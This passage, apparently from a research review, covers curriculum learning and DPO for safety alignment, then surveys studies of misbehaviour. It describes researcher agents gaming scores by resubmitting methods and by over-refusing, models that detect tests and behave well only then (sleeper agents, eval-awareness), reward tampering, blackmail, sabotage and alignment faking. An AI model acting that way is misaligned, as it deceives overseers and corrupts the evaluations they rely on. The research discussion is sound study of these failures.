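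*STAGE* (2026) adapts Curri-DPO as a baseline but measures difficulty more crudely, using model size instead of ratings. A 235-billion-parameter model writes the preferred answer, and models with 0.6, 8 and 30 billion parameters write the rejected answers for the three stages. This works only to the extent that larger models write better answers.

None of these measures considers what the model in training can already do. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, start from the model's own behaviour. Each of their pairs has a safe answer $y^+$ and an unsafe answer $y^-$ to the same prompt. The untrained model writes its own answer $\hat y$, and a small network turns all three texts into vectors $e$ that represent their meaning. The margin is

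$$m=\cos(e_{\hat y},e_{y^+})-\cos(e_{\hat y},e_{y^-})$$

If the model's answer has a similarity of 0.8 to the safe answer and 0.5 to the unsafe one, the margin is 0.3 and the pair counts as fairly easy. If the similarities are 0.4 and 0.7, the margin is −0.3 and the pair is hard. Any two pairs in the dataset can be compared by their margins.

The margin is a rough guide, because it depends on a single sampled answer and on a network that reads only the first 256 tokens of each text. The network also measures overall similarity in meaning, not safety, so an unsafe answer that covers the same details as the model's harmless answer could score as more similar to it than a short refusal would.

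### How Staged-Competence works

Kumar and colleagues combine their measure with a schedule they call Staged-Competence:

1. Sort all the pairs from the largest margin to the smallest, and split them into three equal groups.
2. Start DPO on the easiest group, drawing at first only from its easiest pairs.
3. Widen the pool until it includes the whole group.
4. Make the trained model the new reference model, and repeat with the next group.

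The widening pool comes from earlier work on machine translation. At step $t$ of a stage with $T$ steps, the share of the group open to training is

$$c(t)=\sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T}+c_0^2}$$

where $c_0$ is the share open at the start. Kumar and colleagues set it to 0.01, so after a quarter of the steps the share is $\sqrt{0.9999\times0.25+0.0001}\approx0.50$. Starting with a tenth of the pairs would barely change this, giving 0.51. The pool thus reaches half of the group in the first quarter of the stage and takes the other three quarters to reach the rest. The hardest quarter of the group stays closed until 56% of the steps are over.

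This schedule changes more than the order. A pair that enters late is available for fewer steps, and it then shares each step with a larger pool. Let $d$ be a pair's position within the group, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. If the program draws evenly from the open pool, the number of times it uses the pair, relative to ordinary random sampling, is

$$w(d)=\frac1T\int_{c(t)\ge d}\frac{dt}{c(t)}\approx 2(1-d)$$

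In training equivalent to five passes over the data, the model would see the easiest pairs about ten times, the middle ones five times and the hardest almost never. The easiest quarter of a group takes up 44% of the training and the hardest quarter 6%. A widening pool therefore also reduces how much the model trains on hard examples.

Updating the reference to the current model also has the side effect of returning every pair to its starting weight of one half in the DPO loss, which restores a training signal that had begun to fade. The model can also move further from where it began. Under DPO's exact solution, if an answer earned the same reward $r$ in three successive stages, its probability relative to the original model would change by a factor of $\exp(3r/\beta)$ instead of $\exp(r/\beta)$, before rescaling. A single stage with one third of the usual penalty $\beta$ would have the same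 effect.

### Results on models that had lost their refusals

Kumar and colleagues built their training set from two public collections of human preferences, both poorly suited to teaching safety. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82% of the preferred answers were unsafe, because annotators had marked the safer of two answers and often both were harmful. In HH-RLHF, 87% of the rejected answers were safe, because annotators had rejected them for being unhelpful. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to select the pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs. Every method trained on this cleaned set, so the cleaning can't explain differences between them.

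The experiments used abliterated versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B, so the models had to learn to refuse almost from scratch. Kumar and colleagues trained small LoRA adapters, not the full models, and repeated each run with three random seeds. They then tested the models on harmful requests from AdvBench, SorryBench and HEx-PHI. A program could distinguish these requests from the training prompts almost perfectly, so the tests measured how well the training generalised.

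Before training, the models gave harmful answers to 85% of these requests on average. Standard DPO cut this to 23.5% and Staged-Competence to 9.9%. Five kinds of attack succeeded 37.4% of the time on average after standard DPO and 20.9% after Staged-Competence. One of them, which forces the model to begin with the opening words of a harmful answer, succeeded against Qwen 60.0% of the time after standard DPO and 23.5% after Staged-Competence. The improvement over standard DPO was smallest for PAIR on Llama, where the two methods were within one standard deviation of each other.

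The resistance also extended further into each answer. Kumar and colleagues measured how much training had lowered the log-probability of each successive token in known harmful answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average reduction was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after Staged-Competence. This difference may explain why forcing the first few words of an answer works less well against the staged model. The same difference would also be expected if the staged model had simply moved further from its starting point.

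The improvement would not have shown up in standard tests on held-out preference pairs. All the methods ranked the safe answer above the unsafe one in 84% to 91% of these pairs, and on any one model they differed by at most about three percentage points.

The curriculum seems to have helped about equally on rare and common types of harm. The rate fell by 75% on types that were rare in the training data, from 29.7% to 7.5%, and by 73% on common types, from 16.5% to 4.4%. Kumar and colleagues stress that the largest gains came on the rare types, which is true in percentage points, but those types also started at a higher rate.

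General ability was modestly lower than with standard DPO, by 0.9 to 3.0 points on MMLU. Needless refusals on XSTest stayed at about 1% or less. But XSTest can miss over-refusal of harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, as it did with one version of Self-RedTeam. Kumar and colleagues report no test with prompts of that kind.

Several results limit how far one can generalise:

- On the original models, with their safety training intact, standard DPO already left almost nothing to fix. The largest improvement was on SorryBench with Llama, from 6.7% to 3.8%, in a single run.
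- In single runs on three sizes of Qwen3, the advantage over standard DPO grew from 1.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 13 at 4 billion and 29 at 8 billion. Nobody has tested the method on anything larger than the 9-billion-parameter Yi model.
- Results varied a good deal between runs. The full method left Qwen3-8B with an average harmful-answer rate of 13.3% in the main experiment but 4.0% in a single run with a slightly different split of the data.
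- Full fine-tuning gives a model more freedom to overwrite what it learned in earlier stages, and Kumar and colleagues did not try it.

The curriculum also reduced compliance with harmful requests when the training set was larger and noisier, but much more on Qwen than on Llama. With 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, Qwen complied with 58.5% of harmful requests after standard DPO and 23.2% after the curriculum. Llama's rate fell only from 72.2% to 65.6%.

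### Order, the widening pool and reference updates

Kumar and colleagues also trained models with only parts of the method. "Order alone" goes through the sorted pairs in a single stage with a fixed reference. "Widening pool" applies the schedule above to the whole dataset, also with a fixed reference. "Three stages" updates the reference between groups but shuffles the pairs within each group. They call this version Curri-DPO, although it sorts by their own margin rather than the gap in quality. All results are percentages. The first four numeric columns show harmful-answer rates averaged over the three collections, and the last two show attack success rates averaged over the three models. The GCG attacks are stored ones that Kumar and colleagues had optimised against the original, safety-trained models.

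| Training | Llama | Qwen | Yi | All three | Forced opening | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 22.2 | 38.1 | 10.3 | 23.5 | 45.3 | 23.9 |
| Order alone | 16.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 | 19.3 | 40.8 | 18.9 |
| Widening pool | 18.3 | 18.8 | 4.6 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 14.6 |
| Three stages | 18.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 19.1 | 34.9 | 19.4 |
| Staged-Competence | 13.9 | 13.3 | 2.6 | 9.9 | 22.6 | 8.8 |

The easy-to-hard order alone accounts for 4.2 of the 13.6 points that the full method gains. It lowered the rate for every model on every collection, so it probably has some effect, although on Qwen the difference was smaller than the variation between seeds. No run went from hard to easy, so any sorted order might have done as well.

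The widening pool gains 9.6 points on average, but its lead over order alone comes entirely from Qwen. The pool did slightly worse than order alone on Llama and slightly better on Yi. Since both versions go from easy to hard, the extra gain on Qwen must come from something else the pool does. It keeps easy pairs while adding harder ones, as Bengio and colleagues' definition of a curriculum requires, and it rarely shows the model the hardest pairs. A run with the same frequencies $w(d)$ but in random order would separate the effect of the schedule from that of the selection.

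Reference model updates seem to matter less on plain harmful requests, where three stages of training with updates did about as well as ordering the pairs from easy to hard without updates. The updates may help more against attacks that force the opening of the model's response. On Qwen, these attacks succeeded 59.3% of the time after training with easy-to-hard ordering alone and 43.0% after the three stages with updates.

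Adding stages to the widening pool lowered the average by another 4.0 points, but splitting the data also guarantees the hardest third of the pairs a third of the training. With one pool for the whole dataset, they would get only about 11%. The full method did better while training more on these pairs, which suggests that leaving out hard examples doesn't explain the whole improvement. Kumar and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 0.1 throughout, so their results don't show whether standard DPO with a weaker penalty would have produced as large a gain as the updates did.

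### When hard pairs do harm

Independent evidence suggests that DPO works poorly on hard pairs. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) found that models trained with DPO learn to rank some pairs correctly before others, in a fairly consistent order even across runs with different training data. The pairs learned last have high held-out loss, and training on them made alignment worse. The proposed method, Selective DPO, removes them. The paper argues that these pairs exceed the model's capacity, which implies that a stronger model could learn from more of them.

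In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion about what to do with hard pairs. They divided UltraFeedback into three parts by the difference in rating between the two answers and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The closer the answers were in quality, the worse the resulting model was. A likely reason is that, when the answers are nearly alike, lowering the probability of the rejected one can also lower the probability of the preferred one.

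Ordinary supervised training on the preferred answer doesn't have this weakness, since it never directly lowers the probability of any answer. Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, therefore applies DPO to the pairs with larger gaps, from easy to hard, and finishes with supervised training on the preferred answers from the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps. The table gives win rates in percent for Llama-3-8B, with those on AlpacaEval 2 adjusted for length.

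| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| DPO | 9.4 | 20.4 |
| Selective DPO | 8.9 | 20.5 |
| MixDPO | 14.4 | 16.6 |

On AlpacaEval 2, pairs with close ratings were useful under the right loss. On Arena-Hard, however, MixDPO did worse than plain DPO, so the change of loss wasn't a general improvement. The result also depends heavily on the threshold for hard pairs, which MixDPO defines as those whose ratings differ by less than 0.5. Raising the threshold to 1 cut the AlpacaEval 2 score to 6.5%, and raising it to 1.5 cut it to 3.8%, which is no better than before preference training.

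Pang and colleagues also found that DPO on sorted pairs beat DPO on the same pairs in random order. This supports training on easy pairs first, but the learning rate may be a simpler explanation. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, when a sorted run reaches the hard pairs. With such a schedule, sorting reduces the influence of hard pairs without removing them.

Pairs are hard for different reasons in Staged-Competence and in Kumar and colleagues' data. In UltraFeedback, a hard pair has two answers of similar quality, and the rating may even rank them the wrong way round. In Kumar and colleagues' data, one answer is always safe and the other unsafe, and a pair is hard because the model's usual behaviour is closer to the unsafe answer. These pairs clearly show behaviour that needs to change, so leaving out too many could defeat the purpose of the training. Leaving out pairs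 with ambiguous ratings may do little harm.

### Reasoning problems with known difficulty

If learning simple steps first helps a model with complex ones, the benefit should appear in deductive reasoning. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (March 2026), Mordig, Opedal and colleagues tested this with three sets of artificial problems whose difficulty they could set exactly. The first set consisted of arithmetic word problems, with difficulty set by the number of inference steps. In the second, difficulty was the number of quantities to combine. The third consisted of logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and the others always tell the truth, and difficulty was the number of characters.

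The experiments used six models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, trained on the easier levels and tested on harder levels not used in training. Every curriculum had the same number of training updates. In the main easy-to-hard version, each phase used one difficulty level, and the next phase moved up a level. Other versions went from hard to easy or mixed several levels at a time. The table shows accuracy in percent on the longest arithmetic chains (11 to 18 steps) after reinforcement learning on chains of one to five steps.

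| Model | Untrained | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3 | 27 | 28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44 | 87 | 87 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69 | 75 | 76 |

The order of the problems had almost no effect on final accuracy, although training itself had a large one. Mordig and colleagues found the same with supervised training, with the other two kinds of problem and with the other curricula, including those that began with the hardest problems. The order didn't change the length of the models' answers either. They compared final accuracy under a fixed budget, so a curriculum could still help a model learn faster early on. The problems also lack the ambiguity and noise of real requests.

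An earlier study did find that order had large effects, but neither easy-to-hard nor hard-to-easy order worked in general. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three models with supervision on 20,000 mathematics problems, sorting the same problems by ten measures of difficulty. Some measures describe the problem, such as the number of reasoning steps it needs. Others describe the model's response to it, such as entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in percent on GSM8K, where random order gave 62.5%.

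| Measure of difficulty | Easy first | Hard first |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning steps | 60.4 | 70.9 |
| How hard the problem is to understand | 57.3 | 62.9 |
| Perplexity of the model's answer | 65.4 | 60.2 |
| Entropy at each token | 70.1 | 56.8 |

The better order, easy or hard problems first, depends on the model, the test and the measure of difficulty. When problems were sorted by number of reasoning steps, Llama, Gemma and Mistral all did better on GSM8K with hard problems first. On MATH, a harder test, Llama and Gemma did better with easy problems first, while Mistral still did better with hard ones first.

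Jia and colleagues use "forward" to mean easy problems first for most measures. But when they rank problems by the model's confidence in its top choice, "forward" means low values first, so training begins with the problems the model is least sure about. For this measure, they found that the reverse order, which starts with the problems the model is most sure about, was more consistent.

Some of these differences are probably noise. Each test had 512 questions, so a score near 60% has a standard error of about 2 points. Ten measures, two directions, three models and five tests give 300 scores, and some would look impressive by chance. Each model also has only one baseline run in random order. With Mistral, 18 of the 20 sorted runs beat that baseline on ASDiv, a set of simple word problems, including most runs in each direction, but none beat it on MATH. A baseline run that happened to do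 badly on ASDiv and well on MATH could produce this pattern, and comparing several shuffles would show whether it did.

Jia and colleagues also trained Llama on only the easiest, middle or hardest third of the problems, and the middle third gave the best results for most measures. This effect comes from which examples the model is trained on, not their order. It resembles the preference for tasks with mixed results in eva and AgentSafeEvo.

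### Explaining the disagreement

One obvious difference between these studies is the type of task. Mordig and colleagues tested whether a model could apply known rules for longer, while Kumar and colleagues tested whether it would refuse unfamiliar kinds of harmful request. A model might need early, clear examples to learn to refuse harm in general, but get no similar benefit from short arithmetic chains. Order doesn't matter for every alignment task, though. In eva's experiments on general requests, training on human and rewritten prompts together did about as well as training on them in sequence.

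A better measure of difficulty might also matter. The number of inference steps is the same for every model, whereas Kumar and colleagues' margin depends on what the model already does. That difference can't be the full explanation, because several of Jia and colleagues' measures also depend on the model and gave inconsistent results. Kumar and colleagues didn't compare their margin with another measure under the same schedule, so its contribution is unknown.

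The training loss is a more promising explanation. Both studies that found close or difficult pairs harmful used DPO, as did the studies where easy-to-hard order helped. Mordig and colleagues used supervised and reinforcement learning, and Jia and colleagues used supervised training. An order that delays hard examples, or makes them count for less, would protect a DPO run from a problem that the other methods don't have. But the two kinds of hard pair differ, so this is still a hypothesis for safety data.

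Sorting examples can also change the subject matter at each point in training. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) pretrained models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters on the same text in different orders, for example by how varied its verbs were. One of their orders put much of the computer code early and much of the ordinary web text late. Reversing the verb-based order lost much of its advantage, so the order itself mattered, but they caution against crediting the effect to linguistic difficulty alone. Sorting by Kumar and colleagues' margin could likewise put some types of harm, or one of their two source datasets, first.

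The effect of model size is also unresolved. Elgaar and Amiri found that curricula made training more stable mainly in their smallest models, and the differences were much smaller by 410 million parameters. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the advantage of curricula grew with model size, partly because standard DPO got worse as models got larger.

The benefit of AdvGRPO's curriculum for the attacker doesn't depend on whether a model learns better from a fixed set of examples when the easy ones come first.

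The missing comparisons for Staged-Competence would take little compute. Kumar and colleagues' 45 main training runs and their tests took 450 to 600 hours on a single type of workstation GPU. At that rate, a hard-to-easy control on all three models with three seeds would take roughly 90 to 120 hours. A control that kept the widening pool's frequencies but shuffled the order would take about the same time.

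## Effects on behaviour other than refusing harmful requests

A model can refuse every harmful request and still lie to its user, agree with whatever the user believes (sycophancy), or cheat on a task to raise its score (reward hacking). The attacker-defender experiments mostly measured harmful answers, prompt injection, over-refusal and general ability, so they don't show whether the training also reduces these other failures. Debate and prover-verifier games are meant to make models more truthful, but their experiments mainly tested whether a judge reached the right answer.

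The evidence therefore comes mostly from other kinds of training. Of the studies below, one uses a curriculum and none uses self-play.

### Automated researchers that search for fixes

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to train ten failures out of small open models. (This group is separate from those behind SPIN and *Self-Questioning Language Models*.) The failures include deception, sycophancy, reward hacking, jailbreaks and prompt injection. Deception here means stating something the model privately knows to be false when someone puts pressure on it. The search for each fix works as follows:

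1. Four agents survey the research literature.
2. Five researcher agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, work on the same failure in parallel. Each proposes a training method and describes it in writing before seeing any result.
3. A monitor reads the code and rejects methods that use test data or copy the answers of a stronger model.
4. The method trains the target, a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
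5. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agents see one another's results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

The score combines the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves on each benchmark:

$$c_b=\frac{s_b-s_b^{0}}{1-s_b^{0}},\qquad \text{score}=\Big(\prod_{b=1}^{n}c_b\Big)^{1/n}$$

Here $s_b^0$ is the untrained model's result on benchmark $b$, $s_b$ is the trained model's, and 1 is a perfect result. A method that closes 80%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 32%, below the ordinary average of 43%. A method that makes no progress on one of the benchmarks scores zero.

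This is a search-and-train loop, not self-play, because the researcher agents' weights never change and each attempt starts again from the original target. As in self-play, though, earlier results determine what the target trains on next.

According to Anthropic's summary, the agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For deception, the average over several runs was 85%, while methods proposed by six experienced researchers averaged 20%. The comparison is uneven because the researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after a test, while the agents tried about 150 methods.

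For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The reward-hacking methods, for example, also worked in text-adventure games where a player can gain points by acting unethically. Chen and colleagues then used Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios and converses with the target while another judges the target's worst behaviour. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure, in audits of one, three and five turns.

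Improvement in these audits varied a lot. The leading deception method closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks in the main run. In three-turn audits, scored from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), the winning method lowered the deception score only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the possible improvement. The winning method for prompt injection lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86%. In this comparison, training on honesty tests carried over to the audits much less well than training on prompt injection tests. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may be too limited, or that such small models may be unable to improve much further.

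The main runs also can't show whether fixing one failure helps with another, because the researchers targeted a single failure in each run and audited only for that failure. Two larger runs trained models with 32 and 72 billion parameters against ten kinds of harm at once, including deception and sycophancy. Both models improved on all ten, so the goals were compatible.

But the agents often found that refusing more was the easiest way to improve. In the 32-billion-parameter run, the highest-scoring method reached 48.0, but the program rejected it for over-refusal. The best method that passed scored 21.6. An attacker-defender game without benign prompts creates the same incentive. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) ran a smaller search of this kind for refusals only. The selected model met their limit on needless refusals on the questions used during the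 search but exceeded it on new ones.

In the most realistic test, a weaker Claude model, Sonnet 5, chose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The search optimised the Petri score directly, so this result doesn't show how well the training carried over to other tests.

The loop also had problems that its safety scores didn't measure. The reported methods made every target worse at following exact instructions, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues' check for lost ability could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. The researcher agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result.

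### Transfer from one kind of behaviour to another

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested the wider question at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. A language model wrote difficult situations, each designed to exercise one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness or openness to correction, and each with criteria for a good response. These situations made up 5% of a model's reinforcement learning, and the rest was standard data. A comparison model was trained only on standard data, with the same amount of compute.

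The generator produced cases intended to be hard but didn't adjust them as the model improved, so the method was neither self-play nor a curriculum. The trained model did better on 44 of 53 independently built tests, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the decline was significant on three.

In another run, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The table shows results on tests unrelated to health, converted to percentages, with higher numbers meaning better behaviour.

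| Test | Standard training | With health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks | 13.6 | 40.0 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 59.5 | 66.3 |
| Questions about alignment | 94.0 | 98.3 |
| General misalignment | 84.0 | 87.7 |

The first three differences are statistically significant and the last is not. This is the best evidence here that training on one kind of situation can reduce deception and reward hacking in another, but the model still cheated on most of the impossible coding tasks.

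The reward mattered more than the conversations in experiments by Jagadeesh and colleagues. When they used the same kind of multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of ten tests improved significantly, while rewarding the intended traits improved seven of them. This suggests that changing only the prompts has limits. Even if an attacker finds excellent prompts, a judge that checks only for harm and refusal, as in Self-RedTeam, gives the defender no reward for being honest about anything else.

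Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the training, which is a stricter test of whether it changed the model's general tendencies. Instructing the models to act as bad medical advisers lowered the comparison model's average score on health tests by 0.25 and the trained model's by 0.12. After fine-tuning to give bad medical advice, the trained model's score on the general misalignment test fell by 0.08, while the score of a model from before reinforcement learning fell by 0.36. The second comparison doesn't separate the effect of the 5% from that of reinforcement learning in general.

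### Training on cases that resemble the test

Other results are less encouraging. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude models in fictional scenarios from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They first generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on answers in which the assistant behaved well. The table shows how often the model then misbehaved in the test scenarios.

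| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same kind of data, but more of it | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

In the advice data, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, which is quite different from the test situation. This data worked as well as a test-like dataset 28 times its size, and the resulting model did best on a separate automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on the test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out audits. They consider such training risky because it can make a problem harder to detect without doing much to fix it.

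The quality of the answers mattered as much as the kind of scenario. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which a model rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's statement of Claude's values. They conclude that a model needs to learn why an action is right, not just see examples of it. Self-RedTeam doesn't teach a model why an action is right, because its judge never reads the defender's reasoning.

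Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found further evidence in *Model Spec Midtraining* that examples alone don't determine what a model learns. Before the usual alignment training, they trained models on documents about the values the models were meant to have. Two models given identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on.

Chen and colleagues saw narrow learning in their search loop too. When a team of agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. Of two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model 12% worse on the other. Optimising several benchmarks at once avoided this problem. This is a reason to vary the attacks in self-play, but it also suggests that varied jailbreaks might teach a model only about jailbreaks.

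Kutasov and colleagues also found some evidence that training on harmful requests can improve other behaviour. They ran reinforcement learning on chats that mostly contained a harmful request or a jailbreak attempt, then tested the models on the fictional scenarios. Behaviour in those scenarios improved noticeably faster when they added descriptions of unused tools and more varied background instructions to some of the chats, without changing the user's requests. The training data in this experiment is the closest to that used in attacker-defender games, though no attacker was learning and the extra gain was small.

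Kutasov and colleagues still think training on known failures is sensible for a narrow problem, such as a specific jailbreak. They don't claim that their own methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in tasks that encourage it.

### Learning to recognise a test

Adversarial training may produce a model that behaves well only when it detects an attack. The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt, then tried to remove this behaviour with standard safety training. In the adversarial version, they searched for prompts that drew out the bad behaviour without the trigger and trained the models to behave well on them. The models learned to do so but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

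*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes this as teaching the model to conceal its deception. It can also be described more simply as teaching the model to tell false triggers from the real one, since the attack prompts never contained the real trigger. A stronger attacker would help if it found the trigger, but an attacker that never found it could make the model look safer than it was. The experiment tested adversarial training rather than self-play, and because the flaw was planted, it doesn't show that ordinary training creates such flaws.

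Current models can suspect a test without a planted trigger. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, note that models often recognise an evaluation and say so, speculate about its purpose, and occasionally behave differently as a result. Suspicion makes good results harder to interpret, but it alone doesn't show that a model would behave differently in real use.

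*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment that gave Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but cut that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with exploitable flaws, so its low rate of cheating on obvious tests of behaviour would be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

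Hsu and Arnesen compared how agents behave in tests and in real use at OpenAI when they meet a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models behaved worse in the tests than in comparable real situations, whereas the usual worry is that models behave better in tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose improved its results substantially if the stated purpose was correct and worsened them if it was wrong.

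These two findings are compatible. The line that peralice added told the model that it was facing a benchmark and roughly what the benchmark measured. The results may depend on whether a model can work out which behaviour the test will score, which should be easier for a model that has practised on thousands of similar attacks.

Developers have begun to guard against this. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make audits more realistic. In their larger runs, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model more likely to say it was under test. The untrained models in those runs almost never said this, which makes their audit results easier to trust than those of the newest models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with adversarial audits and monitoring of real use. But monitoring may become less dependable. *How AI systems are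 becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make it possible are weakening.

Self-play could make the problem better or worse. A varied attacker that imitates ordinary use would give the defender few clues that it is in training. AdvGRPO's attacker presented almost every request as research for a novel, so its defender could have learned to look for that framing. Researchers could check by comparing the defender's behaviour on attacks with and without such clues, and in comparable real use.

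### Curricula that teach reward hacking

A curriculum can also teach bad behaviour. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) tested this by training a model on a series of tasks in which cheating was progressively more serious. The early tasks rewarded the model for agreeing with a user's political views, and a later one rewarded it for altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The model was not trained on the final test, which gave it access to the code that calculated its reward.

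After the full curriculum, the model rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%). A model that had not gone through the curriculum never did so in 100,000 trials. Training the model to stop cheating on the early tasks made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it. The rate is low, and the researchers designed the tasks to reward cheating. The result shows that cheating can spread from mild cases to serious ones. Only a run with the same tasks in random order could show whether the order contributed.

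In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to sabotage work, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to be aligned, although nobody had trained it to do these things. The study used neither a curriculum nor self-play, but any method that generates its own tasks could create the same conditions.

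Ordinary safety training on chats made that model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks. Kutasov and colleagues similarly attribute Claude 4's blackmail to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. More varied safety training helped in both studies. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that preventing the cheating helped, as did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks. The second remedy probably works because the model no longer learns to associate cheating with being a bad actor.

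Methods that favour tasks with mixed results are particularly vulnerable to cheating. Suppose a solver attempts a programming task four times, fails honestly three times and passes once by tampering with the tests. The program records one success in four, so the task appears to be at the edge of the solver's ability. A creator such as the one in *Self-Questioning Language Models* would receive full reward for a similar mix of results, and AgentSafeEvo's weighting would give such a task extra influence. Reinforcement learning would then make the tampering more likely. Nobody has measured how often this happens in self-play, but these methods would have to exclude tasks the solver can pass by cheating before measuring difficulty.
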